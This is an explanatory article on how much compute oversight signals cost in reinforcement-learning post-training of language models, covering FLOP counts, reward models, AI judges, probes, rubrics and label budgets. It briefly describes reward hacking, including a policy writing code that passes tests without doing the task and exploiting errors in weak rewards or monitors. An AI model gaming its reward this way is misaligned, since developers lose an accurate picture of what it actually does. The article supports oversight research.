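# Compute cost and the choice of oversight signals in AI training

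## What is an oversight signal, and where does a training step spend its compute?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In a second phase, called post-training, they adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training software changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works only as well as the scoring does. A model can learn to get high scores without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is why developers want to measure more than the score.

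An *oversight signal* is any measurement of a model's behaviour, reasoning, internals or training data that developers use to judge whether the model is acting as intended. Examples include a grade from a second language model, the output of a small classifier that reads the activity inside the network, and an estimate of which training documents produced an unwanted behaviour. The compute these measurements require differs by factors of hundreds or more, so developers run some on every answer and others only on a sample.

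An oversight signal becomes a *training signal* when it changes the weights, which it can do in four ways. It can be a reward, a number that training pushes up. It can be a penalty, which the software subtracts from the reward when, for example, a monitor flags an answer as deceptive. It can filter data so that the model never learns from examples that fail the check. Or it can supply adversarial examples, which are inputs on which the model misbehaves. An automated search finds these inputs, and developers train the model on them.

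An *audit* is a check on a sample of episodes, or on a finished checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), whose result goes to people and does not directly update anything. A judge that reads answers for signs of deception provides a training signal if its verdict feeds the update, and an audit if an engineer reads the verdict and decides what to do next. The difference affects how much compute is needed, because every attempt the model learns from needs a reward, while an auditor chooses how many attempts to check.

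Researchers worried about the overhead of such checks before most current training methods existed. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The tax is whatever developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, and LessWrong's *alignment tax* page includes developer time, compute and lost performance. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the ability a model loses when it is aligned. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' time, payment for human feedback, and compute. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. Leike argued that companies in a competitive market can't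 accept significant taxes unless someone enforces common standards.

The compute used to produce an oversight signal is a development tax, and also a time-to-deployment tax if it slows training. Leike roughly guessed that aligning InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 cost to develop, and that most of this did not depend on the size of the model. But when a signal scores every answer, the compute needed grows with the number and length of the answers. If larger models need larger scorers, it also grows with model size.

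### One step of reinforcement learning

Engineers call the model in training the *policy* and each complete attempt at a prompt a *rollout*. A rollout may be a short reply, a long chain of reasoning that ends in an answer, or a series of actions with tools. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a step as a loop. The software draws a batch of *B* prompts, and the policy writes *G* rollouts for each, for a total of *B* × *G*. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. The software converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse than expected each rollout did, and uses them to update the weights. Then it copies the new weights to the machines that generate the next rollouts.

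In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, "expected" means the average of the group of rollouts for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout *i*, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every rollout in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even though generating the rollouts still used the full amount of compute.

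When all the answers to a prompt earn the same task reward, even a very small oversight signal determines the whole update for that prompt. Suppose the policy writes four correct answers, each worth 1, and a monitor subtracts 0.2 from one of them. The advantages are about +0.58 for each of the three clean answers and −1.73 for the flagged one. A penalty of 0.02 would give almost exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size.

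The number of models in a training step depends on the algorithm. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses four: the policy; a reward model, which scores the policy's output; a critic, which predicts that score as a baseline for comparison; and a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy that keeps the new one from drifting too far. *HybridFlow* (2024), a training framework, divides a PPO step into six operations: the policy generates output, the reward, reference and critic models each process the output, and then the policy and the critic train. GRPO drops the critic. *Taming the Long-Tail* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GRPO that also replaces the reward model with a simple rule that checks whether the answer is correct.

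Some of this work can happen in parallel. Rollouts don't depend on one another, so many can be generated at once. The reward and reference models can run at the same time because both need only the finished text, and the policy and critic can train side by side, as *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out. But each token in a rollout can be generated only after the one before it. In synchronous training, the update can't start until the last rollout has been scored, and the next batch can't start until the weights have been updated. Copying the weights can also be slow. *HybridFlow* cites a 70-billion-parameter policy whose 140 gigabytes of weights took up to 36.4 percent of each iteration to move when generation and training ran on separate devices. Asynchronous systems overlap the phases, but they train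 on rollouts from a slightly older policy.

### Counting the operations

The money and time a training step takes depend on the chip and the software, so researchers often count FLOPs instead. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual rule of thumb. In a model with *N* parameters, a forward pass (running the network to get its prediction) takes about 2*N* FLOPs per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about 4*N*. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains that the backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs because it needs two matrix products for each weight matrix, each as large as the single product in the forward pass. One computes the gradient for the weights, and the other computes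 the gradient passed back to the previous layer.

Each rollout token therefore takes 2*N* FLOPs to generate, then 2*N* for the forward pass and 4*N* for the backward pass when the policy trains on it, for a total of 8*N*. For a policy with 32 billion parameters, generating and training on a 10,000-token rollout takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

Real steps often take more compute than 8*N*. In the GRPO step of Hu and colleagues, the policy and a reference model each reread the finished text before the update, which brings the count to 12*N*. PPO with a critic as large as the policy comes to about 20*N*, not counting the reward model. The 8*N* rule also leaves out the compute that grows with context, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones. As a fraction of 2*N*, this extra compute is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, for a standard architecture.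 In a model with a width of 8,192, it adds 1 percent to the forward pass at 1,000 tokens of context and doubles the forward pass at around 100,000 tokens, so 8*N* clearly underestimates the compute for long agent episodes.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, argue that papers should report separate FLOP counts for generation, updates and scoring instead of a single total. They trained small policies on mathematics problems and varied the split. With rule-based rewards on a 3-billion-parameter policy, updates took about 72 percent of FLOPs in the best runs. That is near the 75 percent implied by 6*N* out of 8*N*, but some of the agreement is coincidental because Wilhelm and Kao trained only small add-on matrices. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model graded the reasoning, updates took about 44 percent in the best runs, because scoring used a noticeable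 share of the compute.

### Why the clock disagrees

Writing rollouts accounts for less than half of a training step's FLOPs but usually takes up the largest share of its time. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) explain why in *DeepSpeed-Chat*, an account of a Microsoft training system. In their benchmark, generation made up about 20 percent of the computation, but a 256-token answer took 256 consecutive runs of the policy. The update processed the prompt and answer together, 512 tokens in all, in a couple of forward and backward passes. Each run during generation has to fetch the model's weights from memory and then does very little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits the speed of generation and the arithmetic units mostly sit idle.

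Batching helps because one fetch of the weights can serve many rollouts, but rollouts end at different times. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 378 tokens and a 95th percentile of 1,373 in a dataset of a million real chatbot conversations. As the short answers finish, fewer rollouts share each fetch and throughput falls. At one moment in the paper's trace, a generation worker with 24 rollouts in progress produced 1,453 tokens a second, while another with a single long rollout left produced 103.

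Wang and colleagues found that generation takes more than 68.4 percent of a step's time. Xiao and colleagues measured more than 85 percent on DeepSpeed-Chat, with about 10 percent for training. Combined with the FLOP rule, those two shares imply that the hardware performed operations at least 25 times faster during the update than during generation. Hu and colleagues also report about 85 percent, for reasoning models. All three papers propose a faster way of generating, so they had reason to pick settings where generation takes a large share of the time. Gholipour and colleagues, who were writing a survey, measured only 49 percent for a 32-billion-parameter policy on answer lengths taken from production traffic. Lengthening the answers to imitate extended reasoning raised that to 58 percent, and they cite other work that found over 90 percent with long outputs. Half is probably a fair figure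 for short answers, and 85 percent for long reasoning on a system without special tuning.

Hu and colleagues reproduce a ByteDance trace in which training a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs took 11 days. The run completed 385 steps, at about 40 minutes each.

Scoring with an ordinary reward model adds little compute to such a step. The model reads the finished rollout in one forward pass, processing all tokens at once, so it runs efficiently, as the update does. In one example set-up in *DeepSpeed-Chat*, which pairs a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 350-million-parameter reward model, scoring adds well under 1 percent to the FLOPs. Its share of the time is less certain. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) observe that neither Yao and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues timed scoring separately. Pulipaka and colleagues infer that the share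 is small, but they did not measure it in a full training loop.

The advantage disappears if the scorer is an AI judge that reasons before it grades, because the judge generates its tokens one at a time, just as the policy does. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) notes that with such judges, all three stages of the step need substantial GPU resources.

The time available for scoring also depends on how slow generation remains. Hu and colleagues' system made training runs more than 1.7 times faster, so a score that took as long as 5 percent of the old step would take as long as 8.5 percent of the new one. But part of that speedup came from giving useful work to GPUs that would otherwise have sat idle until the longest rollouts finished. A scorer could plausibly use the same idle time to grade finished rollouts.

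How often a check runs matters as much as how long each one takes. The ByteDance run paused for about 20 minutes every five steps to evaluate the model, which added roughly a tenth to the training time. Running the same evaluation at every step would have added half.

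## How do you tell whether a signal fits the training budget?

A developer can estimate the cost of a check before building it by comparing its FLOPs with those the training step uses anyway. Suppose the policy has *N* parameters and writes rollouts of *T* tokens. By the 8*N* rule, generating one rollout and training on it takes 8*NT* FLOPs. A scorer with *M* parameters reads the rollout and then writes *J* tokens of reasoning or verdict. Reading and writing both take 2*M* FLOPs per token, so one call takes 2*M*(*T* + *J*). If the developer calls the scorer *k* times per rollout, the overhead, meaning the extra compute as a share of what the step takes without it, is

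$$\text{overhead} = \frac{2kM(T+J)}{8NT} = \frac{k}{4}\cdot\frac{M}{N}\cdot\left(1+\frac{J}{T}\right)$$

The overhead therefore depends on how often the scorer runs, how large it is compared with the policy, and how much text it generates relative to how much it reads. The table shows this overhead for a policy with 70 billion parameters. The last column uses the 12*N* count from Hu and colleagues' GRPO step.

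| Scorer | Overhead on an 8*N* step | Overhead on a 12*N* step |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, reads once | 25% | 17% |
| 7 billion parameters, reads once | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 70 billion parameters, ten separate readings | 250% | 167% |
| 70 billion parameters, writes as much as it reads | 50% | 33% |
| Linear probe on the policy's own activations | about 0.000003% | about 0.000002% |

A linear probe multiplies the policy's internal activations by a single list of weights. If the policy has a width of 8,192, the probe takes about 16,000 FLOPs per token, compared with 560 billion for generating the token and training on it.

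The formula also works for checks on a sample of rollouts, because *k* can be less than one. A 70-billion-parameter reader run on one rollout in a hundred adds 0.25 percent. A developer willing to add 5 percent can run that reader on one rollout in five.

Other published counts fall between the table's two columns. The self-training paper *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) and *sGPO* (2026) both count a GRPO-style step as 10*N*, which would make the equal-sized reader's overhead 20 percent.

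Long contexts have a limited effect on the overhead because attention adds compute to both the scorer and the policy. If the two models have the same shape, their compute grows by the same proportion and the overhead stays at 25 percent. Smaller models are usually narrower, so attention makes up more of their compute. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer half as wide as the policy, the overhead would rise from 2.5 percent to about 3.75 percent at 100,000 tokens. Instructions can have a larger effect, since a judge that reads a 2,000-token rubric along with each 1,000-token answer reads three times as many tokens as the formula assumes.

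### What the formula leaves out

FLOPs don't determine how long a check takes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *work* of a computation, its total number of operations, from its *depth*, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. No amount of hardware can finish a computation faster than its depth allows. The overhead formula counts only work. Ten separate readings of a rollout add 250 percent to the work, but they can all run at once, so they add no more depth than one reading. If a judge writes as many tokens as the policy, it adds only 50 percent to the work, but if it starts after the rollout ends, it doubles the number of tokens that must be generated one after another.

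Some checks take time even though they don't run a model. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings from training a 14-billion-parameter policy. Checking mathematics answers with simple rules took 5 percent of the time in each step, and running the policy's code against tests took 13 percent, although the formula gives zero for both. Some of the code ran until it hit a 30-second limit, and everything else had to wait. When Gao and colleagues made generation faster, the share for code tests rose to nearly 22 percent.

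Memory is a separate constraint. A 70-billion-parameter scorer has 140 gigabytes of weights, too many for one 80-gigabyte GPU to hold, even if the scorer runs only occasionally. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory relative to their compute because they use only part of the network for each token. *M* counts only the parameters in use, but the GPUs have to hold all of them.

Developers who rent a judge through an API pay by the token, and prices don't follow FLOPs closely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) priced a 32-billion-parameter judge at public rates of $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written, although the FLOPs formula counts both kinds of token equally.

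Human time costs far more than compute, so when people supply the labels, a FLOP count leaves out nearly all of the cost. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) puts a human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 and one from a language model at $0.001 to $0.01. In the paper, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, or less than two hundredths of a cent per example. The published figure is more than ten times lower, which doesn't match the paper's own hourly rate.

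### Fixed costs and the break-even point

The formula gives a *marginal* cost, the cost of scoring one more rollout. Many signals also have a one-time *fixed* cost, such as collecting labels for a reward model or training a probe. Taking on a fixed cost to lower the marginal cost is called amortization.

Suppose a check now costs *c* per use, and a one-time expense *F* would bring that down to *m*. After *n* uses the old method has cost *cn* and the new one *F* + *mn*. The new method is cheaper once

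$$n > \frac{F}{c-m}$$

Suppose a laboratory pays 2 cents per rollout for an AI judge. For $28,500, it could collect the judge's verdicts and train a small reward model on them, which would then score rollouts for 0.1 cents each. This would save 1.9 cents per rollout, so the laboratory would recover the $28,500 after 1.5 million rollouts. With 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, that is about 1,465 steps, or nearly four runs as long as the 385-step ByteDance run.

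The calculation assumes that the replacement keeps working. As the policy changes, it may start to write answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, and the laboratory would then have to pay some of *F* again. If it had to retrain the reward model from scratch every 500 steps, the fixed cost alone would be about 5.6 cents per rollout, and the original judge would be cheaper however long training ran.

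Rubrics are a real example. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a list of grading criteria for each training prompt before training started, along with small programs that check explicit requirements such as length. Every rollout for a prompt then uses the same list. When they had an open-weights model write the rubrics, 1,865 prompts took about six hours on 16 GPUs, or roughly three GPU-minutes per prompt. At that rate, rubrics for their 13,000 training prompts would take about 670 GPU-hours, as much as the shortest of their four training runs. A second run on the same prompts could reuse the rubrics without generating them again. For the main experiments, they used GPT-5 through an API. It handled the 1,865 prompts in about ten minutes, on hardware they couldn't see.

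### Four ways to save

Developers can reduce the scorer's compute by lowering *M* or *J*. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter reader with one a tenth the size cuts the overhead from 25 percent to 2.5 percent, and telling a judge to give a verdict without reasoning removes most of *J*. A scorer that uses less compute may make more mistakes, or mistakes that the policy can exploit more easily.

Developers can also make fewer scoring calls. They might check a random sample of rollouts, ask about ten criteria in one call instead of making ten calls, or run a check that uses little compute on every rollout and call the more compute-intensive scorer only on those it flags. Failures in unchecked rollouts can go unnoticed, and a judge may score each criterion less reliably when it handles ten at once.

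Reusing computation often saves the most compute. A probe adds almost none because the policy has already computed the activations that the probe uses. A judge model can also reuse computation if the rollout comes before the question in its prompt. The software can then store the results of processing the rollout and process only the new question on each call. With this reuse, asking an equal-sized judge ten short questions adds a little over 25 percent to the compute instead of 250 percent. But reuse limits what a check can cover. For example, a rubric written before training can't include a trick that the policy discovers halfway through.

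Finally, developers can move work off the critical path, the chain of operations that determines how long the step takes. This saves time but not FLOPs. When Weng and colleagues had their judge grade finished rollouts while the policy was still writing others, the time the judge added to each step fell from 80 percent to 44 percent. But the judge ran on separate GPUs, which can be underused. In the set-up Gao and colleagues measured, a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge was only about 23 percent busy on average. Their system instead puts the judge and the policy on the same GPUs and keeps most of the judge's layers in ordinary memory until it needs them.

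### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

With a fixed budget, a developer still has to decide how much to spend on each label. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, treats this as the central problem of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to judge the actions of very capable AI systems. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), he focuses on an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person could understand after a long investigation. He thinks this case is more important than the one people usually picture, an AI whose actions no human could ever understand. On this view, oversight research aims to get better judgments for the same money, or equally good ones for less.

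On this view, the budget per action determines how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. If they have $100,000 to check 100,000 actions, they can spend $1 on each, which might pay for a quick look at a code change but not a search for a well-hidden security flaw. Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be too subtle to judge at any price. He expects this limit to matter less for the first AI systems with very large effects, because he doesn't think they will be much smarter than people.

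He also distinguishes two ways an oversight process of a given quality can fall short. Its *throughput* is too low if the budget doesn't cover enough labels. Its *latency* is too high if labels arrive too late, so agents wait for approval and online training works less well. Adding reviewers can fix low throughput without making each review faster.

Shlegeris raised the possibility that larger models learn from fewer examples. If so, the best way to train them could be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each, and he asked for research on this tradeoff. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested it in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They set fictitious prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one, where only the ratio matters. The weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters. Mallen and Belrose then trained an 8-billion-parameter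 model to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

The best split of the money changed with the budget. This table gives the basic method's highest accuracy, averaged over three tasks. The last column is calculated from the paper's rounded label shares.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
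| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With very little money, a developer can't buy enough correct labels to teach the model much, so weak labels are the better purchase. They move the model in roughly the right direction, but after a certain number, adding more doesn't help. A developer with a few hundred dollars does best by buying weak labels up to that number and spending the rest on correct ones. With several thousand dollars, correct labels alone are enough, and buying weak ones only leaves less money for correct ones.

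Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the examples on which the model was least certain. Accuracy at $257 rose from 77 to 79 percent, which is within the error margins. This adds a delay, because nobody can choose those examples until the first stage of training ends. Putting two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at no extra labelling cost.

The results on model size give Shlegeris's idea some support. On a test of general knowledge, 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out an 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, reached 92 percent with ten labels. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may account for some of that result, and Mallen and Belrose call their evidence weak.

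These results are for classification with a fixed set of labels. Reinforcement learning adds the risk of reward hacking, because a policy can exploit the same error in a weak reward thousands of times, whereas a weak label in a fixed dataset is wrong only once. The useful share of weak labels is therefore probably smaller for a reward than in these experiments.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at closer to real prices. They estimated that a human preference label, which records the better of two answers, costs $1.30. A synthetic example, in which language models produced both the answers and the label, cost about 1 cent for a helpfulness task and 2 cents for summarization. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each source. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and spending more didn't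 help. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88 to 79 percent as its budget rose to $1,000. Human data helped little at those budgets. At $13,000 it overtook synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarization.

At $13,000, combining human and synthetic examples never gave a better average result than the better source alone. This conflicts less than it seems to with Mallen and Belrose, whose mixtures helped at mid-sized budgets, when correct labels were still scarce, and whose model saw the correct labels last. Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures only at their highest budget, in a single training run. Because human examples were about 130 times as expensive as synthetic ones, even spending 90 percent of the money on human examples leaves about 14 synthetic examples for every human one.

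The more expensive labels weren't always better, either. Training on one human dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, made all three models worse. The win rates came from an AI judge, which may favour text that resembles its own. The judge agreed with two human graders about as often as they agreed with each other, but this was tested on only 50 comparisons per task.

Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the synthetic helpfulness data. Banerjee and colleagues asked the judge about each pair of answers 32 times and took the majority verdict. On average, 92 percent of the votes agreed with the majority. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that the best way to find the better of two classifiers with a limited budget of noisy labels is to buy one label each for many examples instead of several for the same example. The theorem covers comparing classifiers, so it doesn't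 show that one vote is enough for a training reward, but it is a reason to test fewer votes before paying for 32.

### When seeing a reward has a price

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) drops the usual assumption in reinforcement learning theory that the learner sees every reward without penalty. At each step, the learner chooses an action and whether to see the resulting reward. It tries to maximize the total reward, including rewards it never sees, minus a fixed penalty *c* for each reward it chooses to see.

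The simplest version is a *bandit* problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Krueger and colleagues measure its loss over *n* rounds, called regret, against a learner that always picks the best option and never pays to look:

$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option, $R_t$ is the reward in round *t*, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner observes that reward and 0 if not. Worst-case regret grows as $n^{1/2}$ in an ordinary bandit problem, but as $n^{2/3}$ when each observation adds *c* to the regret. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Regret grows faster because of options that are nearly equally good. Trying the slightly worse one normally adds very little regret, but here each observation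 adds the full *c*, however small the difference the learner is trying to measure.

The best strategy is to make all observations at the start and then stop. A learner that skips an observation learns nothing that round and has fewer rounds left to use anything it learns later, so if observing wasn't worthwhile before, it can't be worthwhile now. This argument assumes that average rewards stay the same. In language model training, the policy keeps changing and may discover new ways to cheat, so a developer who stopped checking after the early steps could miss them.

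An observation is worth making if it is expected to improve later decisions by more than it costs. Krueger and colleagues point out that this is hard to calculate one observation at a time, because a single new data point rarely changes which option looks best. A learner that considers only the next observation therefore stops observing too soon. One of their rules instead estimates how many observations it would take to change which option looks best, and compares their total cost with the expected loss from committing now.

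A reward isn't worth observing if it can't improve any decision. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning the reward for that position doesn't help a player choose moves. Similarly, if a signal would give the same score to every rollout for a prompt in GRPO training, adding it to the reward leaves the advantages unchanged. A developer who could predict this would have no reason to compute the signal for training. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) makes the more general point that a person doesn't need to supply any reward that the learner can already predict.

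Sometimes a reward can't be observed, whatever the budget, because the human supervisor is away or there are no sensors where the action takes place. *Monitored Markov decision processes* cover such cases by adding a monitor, with its own states and rules, that determines when the learner observes a reward. Hidden rewards still count towards the learner's goal. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the learner has to press a button to turn monitoring on, and loses some reward for as long as it stays on. Many standard algorithms explore by treating anything unknown as good. A learner that does this values a small coin nearby as highly as a large one further away, so it takes the small coin and never presses the button that would reveal the difference.

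Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, also deal with rewards that no action can ever reveal. Their algorithm tries hard to observe every reward, then assumes the worst about those it has never seen. They proved a limit on how much experience it needs to come close to the best policy under that assumption. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and a monitor that shows either the true reward or nothing. AI judges don't meet the second condition, since they sometimes give a wrong score. A developer could still copy the pessimistic rule by giving the lowest reward to anything the policy does that the monitor can't observe. This would discourage some useful behaviour too, just as the algorithm avoids an unobservable path even when it leads to treasure.

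## What do reward models and AI judges cost when they score every answer?

Running a short program takes less compute than any other way of scoring an answer. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 128 answers per step to school arithmetic problems. A program compared each final number with the correct one and gave no reward unless the answer began with exactly one non-empty block of reasoning. It then multiplied the reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for language and script. Over 150 steps, scoring took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds, which is about half a millisecond per answer. The runs lasted 2.7 hours for the smaller model and 4.0 for the larger, so scoring took about 0.1% of the time.

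These checks covered language and signs of reasoning as well as whether the number was right. When the prompt asked for Cantonese, an answer mostly in Latin letters earned nothing, and one in Mandarin-style written Chinese kept only a tenth of its reward. The policy therefore couldn't make up for the wrong language with a correct answer. But simple programs mostly measure surface features. Part of the reward counted words that typically introduce a step of reasoning, and an answer with three of them earned full marks for that part whether or not its reasoning made sense.

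Programs that run the policy's code take longer, as the timings from Gao and colleagues showed. No simple program can check whether a summary is misleading or medical advice is sound, so developers use a second model to score answers like these.

### Reward models that read once

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how long a forward pass takes in a reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, which has about 400 million parameters, on a laptop GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory. They used 60 prompts with answers from a public Anthropic dataset, averaging 221 tokens each. Timings on a single machine can vary enough to make the slower of two systems look faster, so they ran each system five times on the GPU, starting afresh each time, and averaged the results.

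| Software | Median time per answer on the GPU |
|---|---|
| PyTorch, compiled for speed | 19 ms |
| Custom engine in C++ | 27 ms |
| PyTorch with default settings | 57 ms |
| PyTorch behind a web server | 63 ms |

Changing one setting therefore made the same model three times as fast on the same GPU. On the laptop's CPU alone, the four systems took between 336 and 629 milliseconds.

How the software groups the answers mattered even more. A GPU processes a batch as a rectangular block of numbers, so the software pads short answers to match the longest, and the GPU processes the padding too. The custom engine scored 40 answers a second when it took them one at a time, but only 10 a second in batches of eight padded to a common length. It reached 54 a second when Pulipaka and colleagues first sorted the answers so that each batch held similar lengths. At those rates, scoring 1,024 answers of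 this length in padded batches would take 102 seconds without sorting and 19 seconds with it. Sending several requests at once to one copy of the model barely raised throughput, because the requests queued. Running eight separate copies at once failed because they ran out of memory.

Even 102 seconds would be only about 4 percent of a 40-minute step like those in the ByteDance run. The comparison is rough. Reasoning rollouts are much longer than 221 tokens and many reward models are more than ten times larger than the one tested, but training clusters also have far faster GPUs. The measurements are better evidence of how much time poor software can waste than of how long scoring takes on a cluster.

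### Judges that write a critique

An AI judge that spends extra time writing a critique doesn't always do better on tests than a reward model that scores in a single pass. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on seven sets of human preferences and similar tests. The best single-pass reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 69 percent. The paper's own 7-billion-parameter judge, which writes a critique first, averaged 65 percent, and two earlier judges of that size averaged 58 and 59 percent.

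Among larger models, the order reversed. A 32-billion-parameter judge reached 73 percent, and a 70-billion-parameter single-pass model reached 72 percent. The two would use the same number of FLOPs if the judge's reasoning were about 1.2 times as long as the text it reads, but the judge would still take longer. The models had different developers and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique. Still, the results suggest that a developer who can run only a small scorer may do better with one that just outputs a number.

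Wang and colleagues also measured what a critique-based reward adds to a training step. They were training the policy to judge answers, so it read two answers, wrote a critique and chose the better one. Rewarding only the choice takes little compute, but with two options the policy can often guess correctly. They found that 20 to 30 percent of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from strong models. They therefore had GPT-5-mini compare each critique with one written by a person, and they gave extra reward when the main arguments matched.

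Only some of the training data had human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the result of the comparison. This table gives the time for each part of a step.

| Part of the step | 7-billion-parameter policy | 32-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes its rollouts | 95 s | 376 s |
| Program checks the choices only | 2 s | 2 s |
| GPT-5-mini compares critiques | 113 s | 113 s |
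| Reward model trains and scores | 41 s | 197 s |
| **Whole step, choices only** | **156 s** | **655 s** |
| **Whole step, critiques scored after generation** | **289 s** | **874 s** |
| **Whole step, critiques scored during generation** | **196 s** | **766 s** |

The comparison took 113 seconds at both policy sizes, presumably because the same outside model was used each time. That was longer than the smaller policy took to write its rollouts, but less than a third of the time the larger policy took. A judge of fixed size adds relatively less compute as the policy grows, which matches the overhead formula, although a stronger policy may also need a stronger judge.

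Scoring critiques after generation lengthened the training step by 85 percent for the smaller policy and 33 percent for the larger. Scoring them during generation reduced those increases to 26 and 17 percent. The combined time for generation and judging fell from 208 to 115 seconds for the smaller policy and from 489 to 381 seconds for the larger. Most of the remaining delay came from the reward model, which had to train and score before the policy could update.

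A judge can run without adding time only while the policy is still generating. With the smaller policy, the judge took longer than generation, so it still added 20 seconds.

For the smaller policy, the critique reward raised the average benchmark score from 62 to 65 percent. A developer would have to decide whether 3 points are worth a step that takes 26 percent longer.

The experiment also shows a way to use a cheaper judge, by giving it a human critique for comparison. Wang and colleagues tested how accurately different models could tell good critiques from bad ones on 49 hand-labelled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $15 per million tokens, was right 73 percent of the time on its own. GPT-5-mini, at $2, was right only 49 percent of the time on its own, no better than chance, but 86 percent of the time when it had a human critique to compare with. Matching a text against a reference is easier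 than judging it alone, so a good reference can substitute for a larger judge. However, someone has to write the references, and 49 examples are too few to establish the size of the gain.

### How rubrics multiply the calls

Many answers have no single reference. A report can be accurate but badly organized, or clear but missing a warning. Developers increasingly handle such tasks with a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

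$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, $c_k$ is one of *K* criteria, $w_k$ is its weight, and *s* is the judge's score for that criterion. If the judge handles each criterion separately, a training step with *B* prompts and *G* rollouts per prompt needs

$$\text{judge calls} = B \times G \times K$$

The three numbers multiply, so a developer who doubles both the group size and the rubric length needs four times as many calls.

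In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about scientific documents. Each training step used 64 prompts with 32 answers each. The judge scored all of an answer's criteria in one call, so each step needed 2,048 judge calls. The rubrics had 5 to 10 criteria, so a separate call for each criterion would have raised the total to about 10,000 to 20,000 per step.

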